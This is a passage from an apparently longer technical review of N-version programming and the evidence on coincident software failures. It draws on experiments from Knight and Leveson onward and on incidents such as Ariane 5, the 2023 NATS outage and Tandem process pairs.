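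Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities, whose students lived 3,000 miles apart. This counts against the explanation that the students shared habits learned from the same teachers. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The overlap was very uneven, though. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same one as any Virginia program.

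### What a vote would have gained

Voting among these programs would still have helped a great deal. Averaged over all possible groups of three, Knight and Leveson put the failure rate of a majority vote at 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for a single program. Their counts of coincident failures give a more exact figure for three programs and also one for five:

| Programs in the vote | Average failures per million inputs | Expected under independence |
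| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 3 | 37 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.002 |

A vote of three therefore fails about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 600 times less often. Whether this counts as a success depends on the buyer's needs. Removing 95% of failures is valuable in most software, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

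A vote among all 27 programs would never have failed, since no more than eight were wrong on any input. The highest estimate of the difficulty function θ for any input was 8/27, or about 0.3. The experiment therefore gave no sign of inputs that most teams get wrong, where adding versions makes a vote more likely to fail. Knight and Leveson suggested that more versions might achieve the required reliability, provided that the designer used Eckhardt and Lee's model to predict that reliability.

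Some combinations did worse than these averages. Programs 3 and 20 failed together on 325 inputs, so a vote among programs 3, 8 and 20 would have failed on at least 325. Program 8 failed on only 323. A buyer with those three programs would have been slightly better off using program 8 by itself, but would have had no easy way of knowing that beforehand.

### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson's test uses only the programs' outputs, so it cannot show why the programs failed together. To find out, the researchers traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, about half of which involved two or more programs.

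Several of the 15 conditions require the program to compare angles, and four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the angles' cosines instead. With exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but cosines change very little near 180 degrees. The comparison function used six significant digits, which is enough to distinguish 179.97 from 179.99 degrees but not their cosines, which both round to −1.00000. The programs therefore gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis.

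Another fault concerned the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not see how anyone could reliably prevent programmers from missing a case like this.

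The two faults had different effects on coincident failures. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. These two counts differ because the programs used different methods, which interacted with the fault. Knowing that two programs reflect the same misconception is therefore not enough to predict how often they will fail together.

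Faults that occurred in only one program were often simple slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result along one path, so the function returned whatever was in memory, which caused 607 failures. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. Even the typing mistake had a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations for the large share of common faults. Some parts of the problem may simply be harder than others, which fits what the students said had given them the most trouble. Or compilers and tests may catch most random slips and leave behind the misconceptions that many people share. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification was to blame, because it had been through an earlier experiment and they found no ambiguity in it that would explain the common faults. *Reliability via N-version programming?*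 notes that people often suspect shared specifications of causing common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that tests the idea.

Four years later, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) published a fuller analysis, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which supports the idea that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They also explained that unrelated faults had caused coincident failures because some inputs were special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

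Three points on a line show how this can happen. No circle passes through all three, the triangle they form has zero area, and the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. One programmer may mishandle the circle and another the angle. The two mistakes are unrelated, but the same radar data triggers both. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* reports that related and unrelated errors also caused coincident failures in 20 programs from a later experiment.

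Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes how he and Paul Ammann, who had written one of the 27 programs as a student, tried to map the inputs on which the programs failed. They fixed all but two of the coordinates of the radar points, varied the other two over a grid, and marked where a faulty program gave a wrong output. At the resolution they used, the regions of failure were solid, meaning that the program failed everywhere inside the boundary. The regions differed so much in size that a grid spacing of 0.2 was enough to show one, while another needed a spacing of 0.000001.

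The experimenters' choice of inputs probably affected how often the tests fell in such narrow regions. They generated the coordinates at random, using a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic, and rounded them to the nearest 0.1. Rounding makes exact special cases, such as three points on a line, much more common. The excess of coincident failures is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but its exact size is specific to this problem and these inputs.

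### The objections from UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), attacked the experiment in several papers and talks. So did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson first answered them in private, then published a reply in 1990 that quotes the criticisms one by one.

Some of the disagreement was about which claim the experiment had tested. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, restated his conjecture without saying how improbable similar errors had to be. Knight and Leveson objected that nobody can test such a claim without a number. They tested statistical independence because it has an exact definition and some engineers assumed it. A critic could therefore accept their result and still believe that separate development reduces common faults. However,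 about half the faults in the experiment involved more than one program, which makes that belief harder to defend.

The critics also said they had obtained different results in a project at UCLA, where six teams wrote a flight-control program in six different languages. Testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only two were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the number of identical faults does not establish whether failures are independent, and that the UCLA researchers had published no failure rates. Their own data show that a program with fewer faults can fail more often. The program with the most faults had seven and failed on 883 inputs, while the program that failed most often had only three and failed on 9,656.

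Avizienis's broadest complaint was that Knight and Leveson had not really used N-version programming. He wrote that their numbers measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". In the process he describes, a coordinating team prepares the specification, answers all questions in writing and holds formal reviews. The programming teams may not communicate directly. These rules are meant to close every "fault leak", his term for any way one mistake can reach two teams, such as a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a faulty compiler.

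Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition, which required several independently written versions. They also said that the communication rules in the two experiments were identical. That claim seems too strong, since their students could all have used the same flawed textbook, and they mention no formal reviews in their 1986 paper. But the critics were judging them by a later standard. In *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995), Avizienis wrote that his group had based its rigorous guidelines on four earlier studies and applied them in the six-language project. According to Knight and Leveson, that project took place three years after theirs.

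Nobody in the dispute had run an experiment comparing teams that followed the stricter rules with teams that did not, which would have decided the point. Brilliant and colleagues concluded from the faults themselves that minor differences in the development environment would not reduce correlated failures much. This is plausible because rules against communication cannot stop two people from separately overlooking the same special case.

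Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would not have been enough for such software, but said the acceptance test was meant to ensure that the programs were good enough to study, not to replace the students' own testing. A longer test would have removed the faults they wanted to observe. The programs were also more reliable than those in earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one, the average program failed on 27% of the inputs, although Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the experimenters may have chosen difficult cases.

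More testing would certainly have made the programs better, but it is less clear whether it would have made their remaining failures more independent. In a study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults responsible for correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that the people who write tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers. They also pointed to the six-language project, where two of the 82 faults found before acceptance were identical, compared with two of the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual slips more readily than misconceptions the programmers share.

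Avizienis and Lyu considered the problem too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's flight-control program, and one student had solved it in 327 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. They had also deliberately kept their specification short by leaving out how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results so that the system could compare the versions at several points and, if one had gone wrong, repair it with data from the others. Such repairs required the versions to keep the same internal variables, and the UCLA team even proposed a rule against adding any that the specification did not list.

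This reply points to a real conflict in the method, since the more points at which a system compares its versions, the more alike they have to be. But the reply does not fully answer the objection about size. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in 1986 that many faults in large systems occur where components connect, and that their result applied only to small pieces of them. They defended their choice of problem by arguing that few projects could afford to duplicate everything, so in practice designers would make several versions of only the most critical functions.

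Critics objected to the use of students, though they had used students too. Avizienis stressed that his students had worked in pairs and been paid for a 12-week summer, whereas Knight and Leveson's had each done a class project alone. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay or the time of year would make people less likely to make similar errors. Most of their programmers had less than a year of experience outside university, but more experience did not obviously prevent shared faults. One programmer who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge wrote a program that had several faults in common with others. Another had more than ten years of professional experience and wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

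These two people are too few to show how a group of professionals would have done. *Reliability via N-version programming?* suggests that the programs failed more often than those in later studies because the programmers were inexperienced. That may be right, but a lower failure rate does not imply that failures are independent. The programs written by AI coding agents, for example, failed much less often than the students' programs, but their failures were still not independent.

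The remaining argument was about the vote. Knight and Leveson rejected Joseph's view that a vote without a majority is not a failure, and they answered two other technical complaints. Kelly and others thought it extreme to compare all 241 values as a block, since a system could vote on each value separately and combine correct parts from different programs. A student at Virginia repeated the voting that way and got identical results. Avizienis and Lyu had also wrongly claimed that the experiment used a single true-or-false value in place of the 241 conditions.

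### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded that the programs in their experiment did not fail independently, but said they did not know whether this result would extend to other programs. They denied having shown that N-version programming does not work. Their result meant that an N-version system might be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independence.

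Knight and Leveson also gave practical advice, but its wording differs between copies of the paper. In one copy, they suggest deferring use of the technique in crucial systems until further evidence is available. The journal text, as they quote it in their reply, limits this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independent failures. The broader wording would apply even to a designer who had allowed for coincident failures. In the reply, they insist that rejecting independence was their only conclusion, which leaves out this advice.

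By 1990 Knight and Leveson were openly sceptical of the technique for another reason. They wrote that nobody had shown N-version programming could guarantee the one-in-a-billion failure rate that aviation regulators require, and that it would not be their first choice for improving safety. Almost no study had compared it with spending the same money on better testing or on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program. Without such comparisons, even a large gain from voting does not show that writing several versions is the best use of the money.

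Avizienis had complained that calling the work an "experiment" was misleading because the word implies that others can repeat it. But Knight and Leveson had published the whole specification, and a NASA-led group that included Kelly had by then reached the same conclusion with different programs. The argument over how to interpret such results went on for much longer. In 2005 Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic" in a paper with Cai and Vouk.

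## Later experiments with programs written by people

Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one small program and said they did not know whether their result would extend to other programs. Researchers have since run similar tests on navigation software and on thousands of programs from an online contest. Separately written programs usually failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The excess varied enormously, and in some of the data it nearly disappeared.

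### Twenty programs for NASA

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a larger experiment. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues analysed 20 versions of an aerospace program in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Sixty programmers at four universities had written and certified the versions. Knight was a co-author, as was John Kelly, who had criticised the 1986 experiment.

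The program reads eight accelerometers mounted on the four triangular faces of a half-octahedron and estimates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft. Some accelerometers may have failed, so it must also work out which readings to ignore. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the versions went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before the researchers ran them on 920,746 further inputs. Seven versions were right every time. The others sometimes failed together, with as many as eight wrong on the same input.

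The researchers sorted the inputs into six states, according to how many sensors had failed earlier and whether another failed during the run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, give failure rates for each state, averaged over all versions and all possible groups of three. If failures were independent, a vote of three would fail at a rate of at most 3p², where p is the average failure rate of one version. The rate would be lower still if some versions were worse than others. In failures per million inputs, the results were:

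| Sensors failed earlier | Another fails now | One version | Vote of three | Gain from voting | Limit under independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4 times | 0.02 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times | 0.7 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2 times | 0.004 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times | 122 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 5 times | 0.02 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times | 2,510 |

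In the four states where the versions were most reliable, the vote failed at least 200 times as often as it would have if the versions had failed independently, and in one state about 4,000 times as often. Voting improved reliability very little there, compared with a factor of 19 for Knight and Leveson's programs.

In the other two states, the vote did no worse than the limit, probably because two of the 20 versions were far worse than the rest. According to the failure counts in *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, these two caused about 98% of all failures, nearly always because they had set a variable wrongly or not at all. Some of these mistakes mattered only when so many sensors had failed that the program had to give up, which is most likely in the states with the most broken sensors. Two good versions can outvote one bad one, and only 18 of the 1,140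 possible groups of three contain both bad versions. The large gains therefore probably came more from differences in the versions' reliability than from independent failures.

Cai and colleagues say that voting among three versions in this study gave a gain of 80 to 330 times. But they put the failure probability of a single version at 6.9%, more than twice the rate in the worst state in the table, so the gain they report is hard to trust.

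J. Leslie Walker and Alper Caglayan, who wrote the NASA report with the failure counts, also tested pairs of versions for independence. They traced the dependence in 14 pairs to related misconceptions. They listed another 17 pairs as dependent although the programmers' errors were unrelated. One version failed together with each of two others less often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

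One shared misconception concerned the search for a broken sensor. The program makes six comparisons, one for each pair of faces. If all three comparisons involving one face fail, that face is suspect. Sometimes four comparisons failed, and five teams at three universities mishandled this case, mostly because they had assumed it would never occur. Several programmers in the 1986 experiment made a similar mistake when they all overlooked one special case. Walker and Caglayan concluded that spreading the work over different universities did not significantly reduce related errors.

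*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system tests revealed 61 distinct faults in the 20 versions. Some affected as many as 14 versions, but most of the shared faults were trivial and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

### The same program in Hong Kong

In 2002, Cai, Lyu and others gave a corrected version of the NASA specification to 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Each team of four worked in C for twelve weeks, and its program had to pass about 1,200 tests.

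Some of the mistakes from NASA's experiment recurred 17 years later. For example, 11 of NASA's 20 teams and four of the Hong Kong teams omitted the required step of reducing sensor readings to 12 bits. In both experiments, the part of the program that displays results had many shared faults, although it was one of the easiest parts. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers paid it too little attention. An input can evidently be "difficult" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense without being hard to handle.

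After acceptance, though, the programs behaved much better than NASA's. Thirty of them never failed on 100,000 random inputs. The other four failed on 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 inputs, and there were 57 coincident failures, each involving two programs. The individual counts imply about 63 if failures were independent:

| Programs | Coincident failures observed | Expected under independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
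| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |
| Pairs with program 32 | 0 | 0.1 |

The observed and expected totals agree only because two deviations cancel out. Programs 22 and 34 had related errors in the calculation that detects failed sensors, and they failed together three times as often as expected. Programs 22 and 29 never failed together, because program 29 failed only in exceptional states where program 22 was nearly always right. With so few faulty programs, one more or one fewer could have changed the result. Program 34, which was involved in every coincident failure, was poorly written, and its programmers had hard-coded an intermediate result for one particular test case.

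On these counts, a vote among three programs fails about 460 times less often than a single program. Cai and colleagues report a factor of about 15,000, but they count each coincident failure against only one of the 5,984 possible groups of three. Any two programs belong to 32 of those groups, and when both fail together, the vote fails in all 32.

### Thousands of programs from a contest

Even 34 programs are too few to measure the difficulty function θ(x) with any precision. Far more came from the Online Judge, a website at the University of Valladolid that sets programming problems and marks the answers automatically. By May 2004 people had submitted about 2.5 million programs for some 1,500 problems. For his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) ran programs from this collection on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs for most problems and recorded which inputs each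 one failed on. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) first explored a pool of 36,123 programs for a single specification.

*An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, by Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, uses over 6,000 programs for one simple problem to estimate the difficulty function, which Eckhardt and Lee had had to invent. The function was fairly flat, so pairs of programs would fail together about as often as independence predicts. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, by Bishop and Strigini (2014), reports on about 3,000 first attempts at a contest problem, of which 10.1% failed on the easiest input and 22.8% on the hardest.

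Bishop and Strigini also worked out what such a narrow range guarantees. Call the lowest and highest values of θ θlo and θhi. For a given average p, θ varies most if only the easiest and hardest inputs ever occur. Two versions then fail together with probability

P(both fail) = p(θhi + θlo) − θhi θlo.

Dividing this by p² and choosing the p that makes the result largest gives a limit that depends only on the ratio k = θhi/θlo:

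P(both fail) ≤ p² × (k + 1)²/(4k).

For the contest programs, k is 2.25, so the limit is 1.17p². Whatever mixture of inputs the programs receive, two of them will fail together at most 17% more often than if their failures were independent.

This flat function is less encouraging than it seems, because it was flat partly as a result of the programs being so bad that one in ten failed on even the easiest input. A program that is wrong on everything raises θ by the same amount everywhere, and a pool of first attempts probably contains many of those. In software good enough for a safety system, nearly every team gets most inputs right, so θlo is close to zero, k is very large, and the limit is useless. A cruder limit still works, because P(both fail) never exceeds θhi × p. If at most one team in ten fails on any given input, a pair fails together at most a tenth as often as one version.

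The rest of van der Meulen's results fit this explanation. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable ones, using a pair instead of a single program cut the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average. If failures were independent, the factor would be 1/p, where p is each program's probability of failure, or 10,000 for programs that fail once in 10,000 inputs.

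Using different programming languages for the two programs helped only a little more. The languages were C, C++ and Pascal, and C and C++ are closely related. The gain may also have been small because the choice of language has little effect on the mistakes programmers share about the specification or design, such as overlooking a special case. Peter Bishop's review of earlier experiments, which van der Meulen summarises, suggests this, and also that programmers make fewer mistakes in stricter languages.

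The contest has weaknesses as an experiment. The programs were short, nobody supervised how people wrote them, and a contestant whose program failed learned that the answer was wrong but not which input caused the failure. Its results are most useful for showing how dependence between failures changes as programs get better, because studying that requires more programs than any laboratory has produced.

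### Three ordinary versions or one good one

In *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, Hatton (1997) argued that several versions are a better use of a project's money than a single program, even when their failures are not independent, and especially where failures are costly. He compared the gain from voting among ordinary versions with the gain from replacing ordinary development with the best available. He concluded that voting gains more, and that its advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

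Littlewood and colleagues replied in a 2000 paper. From Knight and Leveson's data they calculated the same gain of 19, while van der Meulen quotes 20 to 50. Figures like these depend heavily on which programs are in the pool. To imitate better development, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs. The gain fell to 11 without the worst one, but rose to 59 without the worst ten and 92 without the worst fifteen. Hatton had predicted this broad upward trend.

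In the NASA data the trend is the opposite, with the smallest gains in the states where the versions were most reliable. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because Littlewood and colleagues changed the pool of programs and kept the inputs the same for the 1986 programs, while in the NASA study the inputs changed and the programs stayed the same. Two bad versions probably also explain the largest NASA gains. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They conclude that dependence can rise or fall as software improves, and that it is very difficult to predict which will happen. This undermines a general rule in favour of several versions, but does not establish the opposite rule.

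In the 1986 data, the best eight of the 27 programs averaged less than one failure per million inputs, making them about 50 times as reliable as the average vote of three. Hatton's case depends on whether a project can produce such a program on purpose by spending more on it. A buyer could pick one out by running a million tests against a trusted set of answers, but with only 200 tests could not tell it from a program that fails several hundred times as often.

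### Running one program on altered inputs

Data diversity runs the same program again on slightly altered inputs, which avoids the cost of extra versions. In 1988, Ammann and Knight reran failing programs from the 1986 experiment this way. The method makes sense for radar because measured positions are never exact and a tiny shift should not matter to the user.

Knight's maps help to explain why the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, since the solid regions where programs failed differed greatly in size. Suppose a region is a band of width w, the failing input lies at a random position across it, and the alteration moves the input sideways by a distance d. If d is less than w, the input stays inside the band with probability 1 − d/w. If d is greater, it always leaves the band. With a shift of 0.01, the program fails again 99% of the time if the band is 1 unit wide, and never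 if it is 0.000001 wide.

Whether a second run avoids a fault depends on the kind of change made to the input as well as its size. Some of the 1986 programs mishandled three points on a straight line. Moving each point separately breaks the line, so a second run will almost certainly avoid the fault, but rotating all the points together keeps them in line, and the program will fail again.

Other faults would survive almost any small change to the input. One NASA version left its best estimate of acceleration unset whenever too many sensors had failed, and slightly different readings would not restore the failed sensors. A programmer's misunderstanding of what the program should do can also affect every input of a certain kind. Data diversity is therefore most promising for faults that depend on an exact coincidence in the input. Such special cases also caused many of the coincident failures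 between separately written programs, so altering the input may help with some faults where adding a version would not. Asking a language model the same question in different words applies the same idea.

### The limits of testing for independence

All these experiments used programs that failed often enough to study. Butler and Finelli (1991) argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no such experiment can establish that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail.

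In one hypothetical example, three versions run once a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of failing on any run, a rate testers could measure. If the versions failed independently, a vote would fail with probability 3p² on each run, or about one in a hundred million per hour. Without independence, the measured rates show only that the hourly probability is between zero and about 1%, so nearly all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming independence.

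To do without the assumption, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. The exact probability that the vote fails is

P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2P(all three fail).

This sum is at least as large as the probability for any one pair. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less than once in a billion hours. Showing this directly takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

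A long test without coincident failures also doesn't prove that versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for a hundred years would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no coincident failure. They might reasonably decide that the versions were independent and calculate a failure rate of three in ten billion hours, when the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

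Butler and Finelli did not think a better model of dependence would solve the problem. Such a model must either include probabilities too small to measure or calculate them from larger ones by some rule. Researchers can check such a rule only on software that fails fairly often, and it may not hold for software that hardly ever fails. The near-independence found in Hong Kong has the same limitation, because the average program there failed about once in 700 inputs.

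Experiments can thus refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it at the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli thought this left two unappealing choices: regulators could lower the requirement to a level that testers can check, or engineers could stop trying to demonstrate the required reliability by experiment.

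## Redundant software in service

Rockets, airliners and business computers have run redundant software for decades, although nobody could prove that the copies or versions would fail independently. Accident inquiries and failure logs show how redundant software has failed in practice and why it has sometimes kept working, but they cannot prove independence. Many of these systems run two identical copies of one program, which makes them the closest precedent for running many instances of one language model.

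### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The European and French space agencies appointed a board of inquiry under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One unit supplied data to the main computer while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reconstructed what happened:

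1. Both units were still running a routine that aligns their sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a launch could resume quickly after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers had kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so a variable that depended on this velocity grew much larger than the engineers had expected.
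3. Software in the backup unit had to convert the variable from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, the conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
5. The active unit had sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
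6. The rocket turned until it was pointing more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight. The airflow tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers included a backup unit to protect against random hardware failures. If a part breaks in one unit, it makes sense to stop that unit and use the other, and the specification required a unit to stop its processor after any error of this kind. On this flight, the rule shut down both units, although their hardware was working.

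The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed that the other three either could not physically grow too large or had a wide margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units on it.

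A separately written program in the backup might have survived if its programmer had protected the conversion. But a second team would have worked from the same specification, which lacked trajectory data and required the processor to stop after an error. None of the board's 14 recommendations was to write a second version. The board did recommend putting trajectory data in the specification, testing with as much real equipment as possible, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate.

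### British air traffic control

NATS, the company that controls en-route flights over the United Kingdom, had a primary and a secondary system for processing flight plans. They were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same kind of hardware. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan stopped both systems within about 20 seconds. An independent panel set out the sequence in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024):

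1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. One of its waypoints was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the code DVL.
2. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, added further waypoints as usual. One was Deauville in France, which also has the code DVL.
3. The primary system had to extract the British part of the route. It found the entry point and then searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were not in that plan. The third, Deauville, seemed to be, because the plan contained the code DVL.
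4. The software matched the exit point to Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. To avoid sending bad data to controllers, the primary system disconnected itself.
5. The secondary system took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too.

Staff then had to enter flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the 800 typical of a busy period. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and other people.

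Each restart in effect provided a fresh copy of the program, with no trace of the earlier failure, but the new copy failed on the same plan. The system that delivered messages kept a plan at the front of its queue until it received confirmation that processing was complete, so it sent the same plan again each time engineers restored the connection. After about four hours NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers worked out how to set the plan aside.

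NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the secondary system was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and broken connections to other systems. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept data that had stopped the primary system from reaching the secondary. The panel also thought the system should have been able to quarantine such data. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that controllers need data on every aircraft. Stopping protected safety, but a quarantine with an alarm might have done so with much less disruption.

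A second version would have been more likely to help here than on Ariane 5. According to NATS, its guide to the route logic covered the condition that caused the failure, but the manufacturer missed it when writing the code. Another team might have included it. NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using different software was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. The company does use diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft.

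### Tandem's loosely coupled pairs

Identical copies did much better in computers made by Tandem, which sold fault-tolerant systems for processing transactions. Each critical task ran as a pair of processes on two processors. The primary process did the work and regularly sent its backup a record of its progress. If the primary's processor halted, the backup continued the work using the same program.

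Tandem designed these pairs to survive hardware faults. Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, calculated the 82% survival rate for software failures that Littlewood and colleagues cite. They studied reports of processor failures from four months of 1991 and found 169 software failures whose severity they could classify as a halt of one processor or of several. In 138 of these, only one processor halted, and Lee and Iyer counted the system as having tolerated the fault. The reasons varied:

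| Why only one processor halted | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| The backup repeated the task without triggering the fault again | 40 |
| The backup did not have to repeat the task | 28 |
| The error appeared only after the task had finished | about 5 |
| The fault halted a processor running a backup | 22 |
| Analysts had not found the cause | 26 |
| The reports gave too little information | about 17 |

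The first group was the only one in which the same program clearly succeeded at a task it had just failed. In one example, a busy processor had run out of memory buffers, but a faulty routine reported that it had supplied one. The backup was on another processor, which probably had a free buffer.

In the second group, the task that caused the failure was lost. For example, an operator ran a monitoring tool with a rarely used option, and the tool corrupted the processor's memory. Backups took over the processor's other work, but nothing ran the tool again. Without these cases, the survival rate is 78%. It falls to 74% without the 22 failures of backup processes, which Lee and Iyer attributed to the complexity that pairs add.

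In 17 of the failures that halted more than one processor, the same fault stopped both the primary and its backup. Comparing these with the 40 successes in the table suggests that a backup that had to repeat the task succeeded about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because it omits many cases that analysts could not explain. Lee and Iyer doubted that a third copy would help much, since a fault that halts two processors may well halt three.

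Jim Gray, a researcher at Tandem, had already suggested why identical copies could help. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), he argued that testing removes most "Bohrbugs", which appear every time, and leaves mature software mainly with "Heisenbugs", which depend on rare conditions and usually disappear when the program tries again. Gray checked the error logs of the spooler, a program that manages print jobs, on several dozen systems and found that only one of 132 faults also stopped the process that retried the work. This result is much better than Lee and Iyer's, but it comes from a single program, whereas they studied operating-system faults serious enough to halt a processor.

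Gray also explained that the pairs had to be loosely coupled because processors that run the same instructions in lockstep fail together on any programming bug. Tandem's backups instead had their own memory, workload and timing.

Keeping identical copies separate is therefore enough when a failure depends on something that differs between them. The Ariane units and the NATS systems were also physically separate, but both Ariane units failed on the same rocket velocity, and both NATS systems failed on the same flight plan. Slightly altering the input, as in the data-diversity experiment, would have done little to protect Ariane 5, because the rocket was still gaining speed and would soon have exceeded the limit.

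Different Tandem customers also ran into the same software faults. Of 153 reports that analysts had traced to a software fault, 110 concerned a fault that somebody had already reported. A fix often existed, but customers who had not yet had the problem were reluctant to install it in case it caused new ones.

### Different software in aircraft and railways

Protection against faults that appear every time requires programs that differ. Airbus used such programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. According to Bishop, the computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other and each running different software. If their outputs differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. The margin is necessary because two correct programs may calculate slightly different numbers.

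Railway signalling makes comparison easier because its data are mostly yes-or-no values, such as whether a signal is on. But two correct programs can still disagree. If two trains need the same stretch of track, stopping either one may be equally acceptable. A system that voted on each signal separately could mix the two choices into a result that neither program produced. The programs therefore have to agree on such decisions as a whole.

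A system that can safely stop when its programs disagree needs only two versions. Bishop compares such a pair with a majority vote of three, on the pessimistic assumption that faulty versions always fail together. If each version has a 90% chance of being free of faults, there is a 1% chance that both versions in a pair are faulty and a 2.8% chance that at least two of three are. A pair's disadvantage is that it can stop unnecessarily, since 18% of pairs contain exactly one faulty version. These figures assume that a fault in one version does not make a fault in another more likely, which may be too optimistic.

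The Canadian CANDU nuclear reactor has two different computer systems that each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, with no comparison between programs. If one system fails to respond to a dangerous condition, the other can still shut down the reactor.

### Why Boeing kept one version

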